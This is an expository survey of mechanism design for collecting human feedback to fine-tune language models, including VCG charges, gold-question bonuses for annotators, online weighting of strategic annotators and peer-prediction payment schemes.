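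Neither setting gives a useful limit on gains from lying. The sharper bound is 0.91 at $\varepsilon = 3$ and above 0.99 at $\varepsilon = 8$. The guarantee also allows a 0.00001 chance that the privacy inequality fails, but this hardly changes the bound. An annotator who supplied 50 of the 90,000 labels probably has far less influence than the bound allows, even without privacy, but the privacy guarantee does not prove this.

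Limiting the gain to 0.05 would require $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 80 times smaller than the setting that worked. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, the error from privacy depends on the number of annotators multiplied by $\varepsilon$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, keeping that error the same would take 80 times as many people, or 144,000 annotators with 50 labels each. A company that collects feedback from the users of a popular chatbot might reach that number, but a team of a few hundred contractors could not.

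## Charging groups for their influence on the model

Differential privacy makes lying nearly worthless only when very many people supply feedback. When those people are paying customers, a developer can instead charge them for the effect they have on each other. Honest reporting is then every customer's best choice, even with only two customers, and the developer can still train the model with the highest total value.

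### Several groups, one model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a provider that fine-tunes a single model for several groups, such as the departments of a company or hospitals in one city with different specialities. The groups share most of their values, so separate models would be wasteful. Each group reports its number of members and a reward model that scores every possible output. All members of a group have the same preferences.

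Every group's scores must be non-negative and scaled in the same way, so that either the highest score is 1 or the scores add up to 1. A group therefore can't gain influence by multiplying all its scores by ten, but it can claim to have ten times as many members.

The provider then looks for the model $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$V(\pi) = \sum_i w_i J_i(\pi) - D(\pi).$$

Here $w_i$ is the size of group $i$, $J_i(\pi)$ is the average score that group $i$ gives the model's outputs, and $D(\pi)$ is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. $D(\pi)$ can be the usual KL penalty, but several others also work.

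### Understating what one likes least

If the provider charges nothing, a group can usually do better by reporting dishonestly. Sun and colleagues first consider a group that likes some outputs more than others but scores none of them zero. This group always gains by understating its least favourite output, whatever the other groups report. The lower score makes that output rarer and every other output more common, and the group likes all the others at least as much. If scores have to add up to 1, the group moves the points it took away to its favourite.

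Suppose there are two outputs, A and B, and two groups with one member each. Group 1 scores A at 1 and B at 0.5, while group 2 scores A at 0.3 and B at 1. With a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best model produces output $y$ with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(y)/\lambda},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $r_i(y)$ is group $i$'s score. If the starting model produces A and B equally often and $\lambda$ is 0.25, honest reports lead to a model that produces A 31 percent of the time. If group 1 reports a score of 0 for B, the share of A rises to 77 percent. Group 1's true average score rises from 0.655 to 0.884, and group 2's falls from 0.783 to 0.462.

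A group that already gives its least favourite output a zero can't lower it further, but it can misreport its scores for the outputs in the middle. Sun and colleagues prove that, under a certain condition, some small misreport of this kind benefits the group. When the penalty is the KL divergence and the top score is 1, the group gains by slightly overstating its score for any middling output that it likes more than the trained model's average output, and by slightly understating its score for any that it likes less. Suppose a group scores three outputs at 1, 0.5 and 0. If honest reporting would produce a model whose outputs it scores at 0.7 on average, it gains by reporting slightly less than 0.5 for the middle one. If that average would be 0.3, it gains by reporting slightly more. To choose the right direction, the group needs some idea of what the others will report.

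The theorem doesn't cover groups that score every output either 0 or 1, or cases where every middling output happens to be worth exactly the average. Sun and colleagues consider both unlikely.

### What each group pays

The remedy extends the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, a standard tool of auction theory in which each participant pays for the loss that their presence causes to the others. To work out the charge for group $i$, the provider needs two models. One is $\pi^*$, the best model for all the groups, and the other is $\pi_{-i}$, the best model if group $i$ were absent. If $V_{-i}$ is the objective without group $i$'s term, the charge is

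$$t_i = V_{-i}(\pi_{-i}) - V_{-i}(\pi^*).$$

This is the best result the others could have had minus the result they get. If the provider ends up with model $\pi$, group $i$'s value after paying is

$$w_iJ_i(\pi) - t_i = \big[w_iJ_i(\pi) + V_{-i}(\pi)\big] - V_{-i}(\pi_{-i}).$$

The expression in square brackets is the provider's objective, calculated with group $i$'s true scores and size. The last term doesn't depend on group $i$'s report. Group $i$ therefore wants the provider to maximize the bracketed expression, which the provider does if group $i$ reports honestly.

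In an example with two outputs and no penalty, group 1 has three members, who each value the first output at 1 and the second at 0. Group 2 has two members with the opposite values. The groups' total values are (3, 0) and (0, 2), so the provider chooses the first output. Without group 1, the provider would have chosen the second output, which is worth 2 to group 2, so group 1 pays 2 and has a net gain of 1. Group 2 didn't change the outcome, so it pays nothing.

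If group 2 claims to have four members, the second output wins by 4 to 3. Group 2 then has to pay 3, which is what group 1 lost, for an output worth only 2 to its members, so it ends up 1 worse off. Group 1 can't reduce its payment by understating its size. It pays 2 for any claim that wins, and its preferred output loses if it claims fewer than two members.

The charge also removes the gain from lying in the example with the KL penalty.

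| | Group 1 is honest | Group 1 reports 0 for B |
|---|---|---|
| True average score of group 1 | 0.655 | 0.884 |
| Charge to group 1 | 0.077 | 0.417 |
| Score after the charge | 0.578 | 0.467 |

Group 1 also has a reason to take part. If it stayed out and used the model trained for group 2 alone, its average score would be 0.529. Sun and colleagues prove that an honest group never does worse by joining and paying than by using the model the provider would have trained without it.

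### Why hardly any other charge works

Sun and colleagues prove that this charge is essentially the only one that makes honesty optimal under the KL penalty and other penalties for which small changes in the reports cause only small changes in the model. Any other charge that makes honesty optimal must equal this one plus an amount that does not depend on the group's own report.

The charge can depend on group 1's report only through which output wins, because otherwise the group could change its report to get the same output for a lower charge. Suppose there is no penalty, group 2's preference for the second output is worth 2 in total, and group 1 is charged 2.5 more for the first output than for the second. If group 1's preference for the first output is worth 2.3, an honest report would lead the provider to choose the first output, so group 1 would understate its preference to avoid the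 charge. If the difference in charge were only 1.5, a group 1 whose preference was worth 1.7 would overstate it to get the first output. Only a difference of exactly 2 gives group 1 no reason to lie, whatever its preference is worth.

The provider may find it hard to recover its costs, because the charge is based on the harm to other groups, not the price of computing. If both groups in the example wanted the first output, neither would change the outcome and the provider would collect nothing. Adding a fixed fee would not give any group a reason to lie, but another of Sun and colleagues' theorems implies that any such fee, however small, would in some cases make an honest group pay more than the model is worth to it.

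### Errors in the reward model

The provider never knows a group's preferences exactly. Sun and colleagues prove that if the provider's reward model is off by at most $\varepsilon$ for every output, group $i$ can gain at most $2w_i\varepsilon$ by misreporting its preferences.

The factor of 2 appears because an error can make the chosen model look better for group $i$ than it is, by up to $w_i\varepsilon$, and can also make the model that group $i$ would prefer look worse by up to the same amount. For a group of 100 people and an error of 0.02, the limit is 4, on a scale where a model is worth between 0 and 100 to the group. A group has no reason to look for a profitable lie if finding one would require spending more than that.

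However, the limit depends on the largest error for any output, not the average error. A reward model can be accurate on the kinds of output that people compared but far off on others, which makes $\varepsilon$ large.

### Objectives that the charge does not fit

The derivation works because the provider's objective is a sum, so the provider can remove one group's term without changing the others. MaxMin-RLHF optimizes only for the worst-off group and has no separate group terms, so Sun and colleagues' charge doesn't apply to it, and in some cases no charge can work.

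Suppose the provider chooses whichever output gives the worse-off group the higher total value, and group 2 values A at 2 and B at 3. If group 1 values A at 3 and B at 1, the provider chooses A, which gives the worse-off group 2 instead of 1. If group 1 values A at 9 and B at 3, the provider chooses B, which gives the worse-off group 3 instead of 2. Group 1 therefore loses A when it wants A more. For group 1 to report honestly, A must cost it at most 2 more than B in the first case and at least 6 more in the second, so no pair of prices works for both.

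The charge also doesn't fit Nash social welfare, which multiplies the groups' values together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but each group's payment is subtracted from its value, not from the logarithm of its value. Some charge can keep groups from gaining by lying exactly when the objective satisfies a condition called cyclic monotonicity, but Sun and colleagues note that this condition is hard to check for a given training method.

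### The cost of extra training runs

The provider has to find the best model without each group's feedback in turn, so a company with ten departments needs eleven training runs instead of one. Sun and colleagues propose two shortcuts.

The method that takes less compute uses the intermediate models that developers normally save during the main training run. For each group $i$, the provider picks the saved model that is best for the others and uses it in place of $\pi_{-i}$. This requires no further training, and no charge is ever negative. But the saved models come from a run that used group $i$'s report, so group $i$ might lie to make them worse for the others and lower its own charge. Sun and colleagues argue that these effects are too complicated to exploit in practice, but they don't prove it.

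Alternatively, the provider can train a model without group $i$ but stop early. Group $i$'s report has no effect on this run, so honesty remains optimal, but the charges are too low. In the example with three members against two, suppose a short run without group 1 yields a model that gives the second output only 60 percent of the time. Group 1 then pays 1.2 instead of 2. If group 2 also preferred the first output, the finished model would serve it better than the short run did, and the provider would have to pay 0.8 to group 1.

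Neither shortcut fixes a problem in the main training run. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) point out in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* that VCG charges guarantee honesty only if the provider finds the exact optimum. If training stops at a model that is good but not optimal, a group may be able to steer it to a better one by lying. Real training rarely finds the exact optimum, so a provider that uses Sun and colleagues' charge gets an approximation of the theorem's guarantee.

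### Charging for single answers

The provider can avoid both the extra runs and the need for an exact optimum by charging people for their influence on a small decision that it can solve completely.

In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, annotators divide 100 percent among the possible answers to each question instead of picking one. One way to combine these reports is to take the lowest percentage that anyone gave each answer and rescale the results to add up to 100. Suppose one annotator's honest split between two answers is 60–40 and everyone else's is 20–80. The lowest percentages are 20 and 40, so the result is about 33–67. If the first annotator reports 87–13 instead, the lowest percentages become 20 and 13, and the result is about 60–40, that annotator's honest split.

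To prevent this, the developer chooses the split with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports, and charges each annotator for the distance their report adds between the chosen split and the others' reports. Different measures of distance give different rules for combining reports, and the rule in the example is a limiting case. Each question requires a small optimization but no training.

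This simplicity depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that every annotator assigns the same monetary cost to a given distance, so the developer never has to ask how much anyone cares. The second is that annotators care only about the combined answer to the question in front of them. Someone who wants to change how the model answers other questions may still gain by lying, because reward models generalize.

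Soumalias and colleagues propose MOSAIC, an auction for advertisers who want a chatbot to mention their products. It charges them for influence on one reply to one user. The platform generates candidate replies, and each advertiser reports how much each reply is worth to it. The platform then draws one reply at random, favouring those with high total value to the advertisers and those that the original chatbot would be likely to give. Users don't bid, so their only protection is the weight given to the original chatbot's likely replies.

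The platform's objective has the same form as Sun and colleagues', with a KL penalty. But on a fixed list, a simple formula gives the best probabilities, so the platform can find them exactly, and honesty is optimal however short the list. Suppose the platform would choose between two replies with equal probability if an advertiser were absent. The first reply is worth 1 to the advertiser, the second is worth nothing, and the strength of the penalty is 1. The advertiser's report raises the chance of the first reply to 73 percent, and it pays 0.11 on average for an expected gain of 0.23.

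Some advertisers may lose out even if they are honest, because a reply can be worth less than nothing to them. Soumalias and colleagues guarantee only that an advertiser who wouldn't mind any of the candidate replies won't lose on average by taking part. They tested the mechanism on 50 user questions, with two invented advertisers for each and a small open model, Llama 2. With 20 candidate replies, the results came close to their estimate of the ideal and took about as much computation as five ordinary replies. Language models also played the advertisers, so the test shows that the mechanism needs a manageable amount of computation, but not how real bidders would behave.

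### Learning values from comparisons

All these charges require people to put numbers on outputs, which most annotators would find much harder than choosing the better of two answers. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, combine comparisons with VCG payments. In their setting, a planner divides a task among people who each bear a private cost. The planner asks every person to compare pairs of ways to divide it, estimates each person's costs from their own answers with the Bradley-Terry model, and uses the estimates to choose a division and calculate payments.

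The most that anyone can gain by answering falsely is, leaving out constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{K}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features that determine a person's costs and $K$ is the number of comparisons each person makes. Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the limit. The theorem also requires more than $d(d+1)/2$ comparisons per person, which is 5,050 for 100 features. If the planner repeats the process for $T$ rounds, a person's total gain from lying grows at most in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, so the average gain per round shrinks toward zero.

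Landolt and colleagues presented this work at AISTATS 2026, a machine learning conference. They tested it on a simulated electricity market that pays households to use less heating or cooling at busy times. They tried four ways of misstating costs, with 1,000 comparisons per household. The largest gain from misstating was 0.03, compared with 0.22 when the planner paid each household its apparent costs.

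Nobody has shown that the method works for language models. It assumes that costs are linear in known features and that the planner knows how consistently people choose. Someone who is more consistent than the planner assumes will seem to care more than they do, even if they answer honestly. If the method did work for language models, a provider could use it to shrink $\varepsilon$ in Sun and colleagues' limit on the gain from lying.

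### Whom a developer can charge

Charging suits customers such as the hospitals and company departments in Sun and colleagues' examples, who use the model themselves, care about how it behaves, and already expect a bill. But the provider has to set a price for each point on the reward scale. If it charges \$20 per point and a group's members value a point at only \$10 each, the group does best by reporting half its true size.

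The provider also has to make sure that the groups are separate. Suppose group 1's total values for two outputs are again (3, 0), but groups 2 and 3 each have one member and total values of (0, 1). The first output wins by 3 to 2 if everyone is honest. If groups 2 and 3 both claim to have four members, the second output wins by 8 to 3. It would still win by 4 to 3 if either group were removed, so neither pays anything. One customer with two accounts could do the same.

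Charges make much less sense for annotators whom the developer pays. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback* suggests that a government could tax annotators or that a large technology company could deduct the charge from their pay. Adding a fixed wage would not affect the incentives, but a contractor who never uses the model gains nothing from influencing it and cares only about avoiding the charge. The safest way to avoid it is to report whatever the others are likely to report, which gives the developer no new information. Charges also don't reward anyone for reading the answers carefully. *VickreyFeedback* (2024) instead uses a VCG auction in which a model's owner buys preference data and tries to reward high-quality responses.

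## Rewarding annotators for answers that can be checked

Charging contractors for influence gives them no reason to read the answers carefully. A developer can give them one by paying a bonus for correct responses to gold questions, which are hidden test questions with known answers.

### How large the bonus must be

Suppose a share $q$ of the questions are gold, and the annotator can't tell which. The developer pays a bonus $B$ for each correct gold answer. A careful answer costs the annotator $c$ in time and attention and is right with probability $a_1$. A guess costs nothing and is right with probability $a_0$. Careful work earns an average of $qBa_1 - c$ per question and guessing earns $qBa_0$, so careful work pays only if

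$$qB(a_1-a_0) > c.$$

If care costs \$0.20 per question, one question in ten is a gold question with a known answer, and accuracy is 0.9 with care and 0.5 without, then the bonus for a correct gold answer must be at least $0.20/(0.1\times0.4)$, or \$5. At \$5 the annotator nets an average of \$0.25 per question with or without care, and a larger bonus makes care the better choice.

The developer pays an average bonus of \$0.45 per question for effort that costs \$0.20. The other \$0.25 is what the annotator could have earned by guessing. The developer can recover it by lowering base pay, unless a minimum wage or competition for workers prevents this. Doubling the number of gold questions halves the bonus $B$ but leaves the average payment the same, because only the product $qB$ matters.

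### What a check can reveal

The gap between careful work and guessing is often much smaller than 0.4 in preference data. *How Humans Help LLMs* models an annotator who reads a share $\eta$ of the questions carefully and labels the rest by coin toss. On a careful question, the annotator prefers response 1 with probability $p$. An expert who labels the same pair prefers it with probability $p_e$. The chance that their labels match is

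$$\frac{1+s\eta}{2}, \qquad s = 4\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac12\right).$$

The number $s$ measures how much the company learns from a match about the annotator's care. If the annotator and the expert have the same preferences, and the costs and checking rate are the same as in the \$5 example, the required bonus depends heavily on how one-sided the question is.

| Chance that each prefers response 1 | Match rate with care | Match rate when guessing | Bonus needed per match |
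|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 50% | \$4.94 |
| 60% | 52% | 50% | \$100 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No bonus is enough |

The paper also calculates how many labels an expert would have to check to tell careful annotators from careless ones. On three of four preference datasets, the number is roughly 100 to 500 per annotator, even if the expert knows the true preference probabilities. For someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, that is between a tenth and half of a week's labels. A company that could pay for that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling.

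The paper's alternative is to show annotators some pairs twice and compare their two labels. An annotator who guesses matches their earlier label half the time. In the paper's main calculations, a careful annotator does so 99 percent of the time, however contested the question is. But the model assumes that careless labels are random. An annotator who always picks the longer response would pass every check without reading anything.

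### Testing someone who reacts to the test

*How Humans Help LLMs* and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* both use a principal-agent model, the standard economic model of hiring someone whose effort is hidden. The company announces a pay rule, the annotator chooses how much effort to make, and the company sees only the results of $n$ checks. Each increase in quality burdens the annotator at least as much as the one before and adds at most as much value for the company. Annotators are also risk-averse, so they prefer a certain \$5 to an uncertain payment that averages \$5. Both papers compare the company's payoff with what it would earn if it could observe effort and pay for the best amount.

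Many companies pay a base wage plus one bonus for passing a test, such as getting 85 of 100 gold questions right. If annotators didn't react to the test, its errors would shrink exponentially as the company added questions, because someone whose true accuracy is 90 percent would become less likely to score below 85 percent. But an annotator who is almost certain to pass can save effort by working a little less carefully, and will do so until the added risk of failing outweighs the effort saved. Longer tests let annotators aim closer to the pass mark. To keep their accuracy at its target, the company has to raise the pass mark toward that target, so some annotators who meet the target still fail by bad luck.

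One case in the proof in *Golden Questions* shows the size of the effect. Suppose each gold answer receives a quality score, an annotator's scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the bonus is worth just enough to the annotator to make up for the effort of raising their average score by one point.

| Gold questions | Gap between target and pass mark | On-target annotators who miss the bonus | Who would miss it if the gap stayed at 0.17 and effort didn't change |
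|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 2.1% | 0.04% |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.3% | Practically none |

The last column shows the ordinary statistical case, where the annotator's quality is fixed. The third column falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, the rate that *Golden Questions* proves for a broad class of tests.

That rate measures the variance of the pass-or-fail result under the best bonus contract that still makes the annotator choose the target effort. Since nearly every annotator who makes that effort passes, this variance is almost the same as the share who miss the bonus. The company's payoff falls short of the ideal by an amount of the same order, because a risk-averse annotator demands higher average pay when the bonus is uncertain. The rate measures neither the number of wrong labels in the data nor the error in estimating an annotator's quality, which shrinks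 as $1/\sqrt n$.

Paying a small amount for each correct gold answer, as in the \$5 example, works better by this measure. *How Humans Help LLMs* proves that the shortfall then shrinks as $1/n$, and that no other contract makes it shrink faster. Going from 100 gold questions to 400 cuts it to about a quarter, compared with a little under half for the single bonus. *Golden Questions* argues that a pass mark still has an advantage, because it gives the company clearer control over the quality annotators choose.

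Both rates depend on risk aversion. If annotators cared only about average pay, and the company could set base pay as low as it liked, one gold question would be enough to achieve the ideal result. Few people are very averse to risk over a few dollars, so the difference between the contracts matters most when a large part of someone's income depends on one test.

### Choosing the questions

*Golden Questions* recommends gold questions with near-certain answers. On a contested question, careful annotators disagree, so a wrong answer doesn't show carelessness, and more effort doesn't make the "right" answer more likely. Matching an expert also gives less information as answers become less certain, so the required number of checks grows quickly. For annotators who are careful 90 percent of the time, a company needs about 870 times as many checks on the 60 percent questions in the first table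 as on the 95 percent questions to get equally close to the ideal payoff.

Gold questions should also look like ordinary ones, because annotators who recognize them can read only those carefully and guess on the rest. In a test with paid annotators, ordinary-looking gold questions separated careful workers from careless ones better than obvious attention checks did.

The paper finds suitable questions by picking the pairs on which a trained reward model's predicted preference is furthest from 50 percent. In most of the six datasets tested, the model's choice matched the recorded label on more than 90 percent of the most certain tenth of pairs. Human experts can then remove the remaining doubtful cases.

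These two requirements conflict because the most certain pairs are also the easiest. If annotators get them right 85 percent of the time at a glance and 95 percent of the time with careful reading, the gap is only 0.1, and the bonus in the earlier example rises from \$5 to \$20. Another AI model may also correctly answer the questions that are easy for a reward model, so annotators who paste them into a chatbot would probably pass.

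The company also needs enough gold questions, from a few tens to about a hundred, because annotators can learn a small set more easily. Suppose it has 100 and each annotator sees 10 of them at random. Twenty annotators who compare notes will together have seen about 88. They can tell which questions are gold because a gold question goes to many people, while an ordinary one may go to only one. The company can make this harder by replacing gold questions regularly and sending some ordinary questions to many annotators.

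### When a firm hires the annotators

Developers often buy labels from a firm that hires the workers. *How Humans Help LLMs* mentions Scale AI, Appen and Outlier, but its model has only a company and an annotator. With a firm in between, the bonus condition has to hold at both levels, so the developer must make careful work profitable for the firm, and the firm must make it profitable for its workers.

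The developer sees the finished labels and the scores on its own gold questions, but usually not who did the work, how long it took or what they earned. The firm can see all of that, along with each worker's score on its own gold questions. Only the workers know how carefully they read, and they may not know what the developer pays for quality.

Suppose the developer and the firm each hide gold questions in a different tenth of the work, and the firm pays workers the \$5 bonus from the earlier example. The firm then pays careful workers an average bonus of \$0.45 per label. Careful work raises accuracy on the developer's gold questions by 0.4, so if the firm can't lower base pay, the developer's bonus to the firm must be at least $0.45/(0.1\times0.4)$, or \$11.25. If the firm can cut base pay by the \$0.25 per label that a guesser would average in bonuses, a \$5 bonus from the developer is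 enough.

A firm that learns which questions are the developer's gold can gain even more by giving those to its best workers and letting everyone else guess on the rest. Its scores on the gold questions stay at 90 percent, while the accuracy of all the labels together falls to 54 percent. On 100,000 labels, the firm saves about \$40,500 in worker bonuses. A larger bonus from the developer doesn't remove this temptation, because the firm collects it either way and still saves the cost of careful work on the other 90 percent of the questions.

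The firm has good reason to keep its own gold questions secret, since it would otherwise pay workers for guesses. But it gains from leaking the developer's questions to workers when the leak raises its bonus, or when the developer removes workers who fail and the firm would have to replace them. If the developer relies on the firm's own quality scores, the firm can choose easy questions.

| What the developer pays for | The firm's cheapest way to earn it |
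|---|---|
| Every label delivered | Let workers guess |
| Correct answers to hidden gold questions | Find out which they are and take care only with those |
| Correct answers in a sample chosen after delivery | Take care only where the answer is clear |
| Quality bonuses that go straight to workers | Leak gold answers, if the firm takes a cut or would lose workers who fail |

The most direct way to prevent leaks is to choose the sample after delivery, because nobody can leak a choice the developer hasn't made yet. The developer can hold back part of the payment until its own experts have checked, say, 300 labels with clear answers. A firm that took care with only a tenth of the work would score about 54 percent instead of 90, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

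The developer also has to decide how much feedback to give the firm. Reporting which gold questions workers got wrong reveals those questions, but with only an overall score, the firm can't tell which workers to reward or retrain. The developer can report individual results if it never uses those questions again.

### Paying with influence

A developer can also reward accurate annotators with more influence over the model. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) studies annotators who want as much influence as possible over many rounds of training. In each round, every annotator reports a probability that one response is better than another. The developer trains the model on a weighted average of the reports and later learns which response was better.

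Some weighting rules reward exaggeration. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, the 2026 extension, gives the example of a rule that sets an annotator's weight to 1 if the report was within 0.2 of the outcome (1 or 0), to 0.5 if it was within 0.5, and to 0 otherwise. An annotator who believes the probability that the outcome will be 1 is 0.6 can expect a weight of 0.3 by reporting 0.6 and a weight of 0.6 by reporting 0.8.

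Hao and Duan's rule multiplies each annotator's weight after every round by

$$1-\alpha\times(\text{average squared error in that round}),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and an annotator believes the probability is 0.7. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.21, and the weight shrinks to 97.9 percent of its old value on average. Reporting 1 gives an expected error of 0.30, and the weight shrinks to 97.0 percent. Honesty is best in general because reporting $r$ instead of the true belief $b$ adds exactly $(r-b)^2$ to the expected error.

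Whether annotators do best by reporting honestly depends on the exact formula. Hedge, a standard online learning method, shrinks weights exponentially with the error. With a learning rate of 1, the annotator who believes 0.7 does best by reporting about 0.81, though smaller learning rates reduce the exaggeration.

The guarantee concerns regret, which is the total squared error of the developer's combined estimates minus that of the single annotator who turns out to be most accurate. With $N$ annotators and $T$ rounds, the 2026 paper proves that regret is at most

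$$3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

Average regret per round therefore shrinks toward zero, but slowly. With 50 annotators and weekly rounds, the bound after a year is 0.58 per round, which is too large to be useful because a developer who always answered 0.5 would have a squared error of only 0.25. After 500 rounds, or nearly ten years, the bound is 0.19. The bound covers the worst case, and the rule did better in a simulation with five annotators, where the most accurate one held over 90 percent of the weight after 500 rounds. The simulated annotators followed fixed patterns, so the result doesn't show how people would respond.

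Hao and Duan also prove that taking the median report fails in this setting. Because annotators want their own report to be the chosen one, they all converge on a common number that need not match what any of them believes. The earlier results on the median are consistent with this because they assume that people want the outcome to be close to their own opinion. The 2026 paper shows that the median can also fail when everyone is honest. If one annotator is always right and two always report 0.5, the median is 0.5 and its squared error is 0.25 in every round, so regret grows by 0.25 per round and the developer never learns whom to trust.

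The method depends on finding out later which annotators were right. In the 2024 paper, this information comes from customers' experience with the model. The 2026 paper considers questions with a physical answer, such as whether a road is congested, which the developer can check against sensors in the pavement. It notes that such checks are unavailable for ordinary crowd work on platforms like Mechanical Turk. Occasional errors in the later check do limited harm. If the check is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, an annotator's best report differs from their true belief by at most $\epsilon$, and average regret rises by at most $2\epsilon$.

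The proof of honesty also assumes that annotators want weight for its own sake. An annotator who wants to change the model could build up weight by answering checkable questions honestly, then use it to sway the answers to questions nobody will check. In the five-annotator simulation, someone with 90 percent of the weight could set the answer almost alone.

### Questions with no gold answer

On an evenly contested question, careful reading doesn't make an annotator more likely to give any particular answer, so the gap in the bonus condition is zero and no bonus is large enough to satisfy the condition. These questions are common. In the PKU dataset, one of the four that *How Humans Help LLMs* examines, most pairs have preference probabilities close to 50 percent.

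A developer can still use gold questions to find annotators who are careful on clear cases and hope that they are equally careful on contested ones. But annotators who can tell the two apart have no financial reason to be careful on the contested ones. Asking a contested question twice can expose random answers, but not a lie that the annotator repeats. Treating the majority view on such a question as the gold answer doesn't help, because it rewards annotators for agreeing with the majority.

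## Paying annotators by comparing their answers with each other's

A developer can also pay annotators without knowing any correct answers, by comparing their answers with each other's. Two people who read the same outputs carefully will agree more often than two people who guess, so agreement is some evidence of care. But paying for agreement alone can fail, because annotators can agree without reading anything.

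Suppose two annotators each earn \$1 if they choose the same output from a pair. Careful reading costs \$0.20 in time and attention and finds the better output 90 percent of the time. The better output is equally likely to come first or second. Two careful annotators then agree 82 percent of the time. The table gives one annotator's average earnings after the cost of reading.

| | The other reads carefully | The other always chooses the first output |
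|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | \$0.62 | \$0.30 |
| Always chooses the first output | \$0.50 | \$1.00 |

An annotator does best by reading if the other one reads, and by choosing the first output if the other one does that. Both patterns are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither annotator gains by changing their behaviour alone. The equilibrium in which neither reads pays \$0.38 more. Economists call it uninformative because the developer learns nothing from the answers.

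The schemes in this section try to make honest, careful work an equilibrium, and preferably the one that pays most. This is a weaker aim than strategyproofness, since honesty only has to be an annotator's best strategy when the other annotators are honest too.

### Peer prediction with known probabilities

Paying annotators simply for agreeing can also reward lying when everyone else is honest. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give the example of an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller of excellent reputation. This buyer still expects the next buyer to have a good experience, so a reward for matching the next rating would lead the buyer to hide the bad experience.

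Their remedy, peer prediction, pays each rater according to how well their answer predicts another rater's. In their numerical example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor, and a rater likes a good product 85 percent of the time and a poor one 45 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a rater who liked the product should expect another rater to like it with probability 71 percent. A rater who disliked it should still expect another to like it with probability 54 percent, so if raters were paid simply for agreeing, this rater would do better by claiming to have liked it.

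Under peer prediction, the developer turns each answer into a forecast and pays for the forecast's accuracy. If rater $i$ answers $a_i$ and another rater $j$ answers $a_j$, one possible payment is

$$\ln g(a_j \mid a_i),$$

where $g(a_j\mid a_i)$ is the probability that $j$ gives the answer $a_j$ if $i$'s answer is honest. The logarithm is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster earns most on average by stating the true probabilities. A rater who disliked the product and reports this expects $0.54\ln 0.54 + 0.46\ln 0.46$, or −0.69. Claiming to have liked it gives $0.54\ln 0.71 + 0.46\ln 0.29$, or −0.75. Adding 1.25 to every payment makes them all positive without affecting the incentive, and the developer can multiply them by any amount to cover the cost of effort.

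The developer has to know the 50, 85 and 45 percent in advance. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating such numbers from past ratings, which suits a website with a long history of reviews better than a developer who collects a few labels on each new output.

Uninformative equilibria also remain. If every rater always claims to like the product, each receives $\ln 0.71$, or −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, note that in the early peer prediction schemes always answering "good" and always answering "bad" are both equilibria, and that at least one pays more than honest answers.

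### Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need to know the probabilities by asking people for two things: their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Someone who gives answer $k$ scores

$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k} + \alpha\sum_m \bar x_m\ln\frac{y_m}{\bar x_m}.$$

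Here $\bar x_k$ is the share of people who gave answer $k$, and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of people's predictions of that share. The second part rewards accurate predictions. In it, $y_m$ is the person's own prediction of the share who gave answer $m$, and $\alpha$ is a positive weight.

In the product example, the result of the first part depends on whether the product is good or poor when there are many honest raters.

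| | Share who like it | Average prediction of that share | Score for "liked it" | Score for "disliked it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good product | 85% | 68% | 0.22 | −0.73 |
| Poor product | 45% | 61% | −0.30 | 0.38 |

A rater who disliked the product should think there is a 79 percent chance that it is poor. An honest answer therefore scores 0.15 on average and a false one −0.19, even though the rater expects most people to have liked the product. People tend to treat their own reaction as evidence about other people's, so those who disliked the product predict more dislikes than others do and expect the crowd's average prediction of dislikes to be too low.

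Asking for a prediction on every question adds work, and Dasgupta and Ghosh object that the guarantee holds only as the number of people answering each question grows without limit. RLHF datasets often have only a few labels per pair. Dasgupta and Ghosh also discuss a later version that works for small groups, but it lets everyone earn the maximum by giving the same answer without looking at the question.

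### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh use the fact that annotators answer many questions. They pay for agreement on a shared question and subtract the agreement that the two annotators' habits would produce anyway. For a question with two answers, such as whether a response is acceptable, annotator $i$'s reward is

$$A - \big[h_ih_j+(1-h_i)(1-h_j)\big].$$

$A$ is 1 if annotators $i$ and $j$ agree on the shared question and 0 if they don't. The developer calculates $h_i$ and $h_j$, the share of the time each annotator answers "acceptable", from other questions, which are different for each annotator.

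Suppose 80 percent of responses are acceptable and a careful annotator judges a response correctly 90 percent of the time. Careful annotators then answer "acceptable" 74 percent of the time.

| Behaviour | Agreement on the shared question | Agreement expected by chance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read carefully | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| One reads, one always answers "acceptable" | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |
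| Both always answer "acceptable" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both answer "acceptable" at random 80 percent of the time | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
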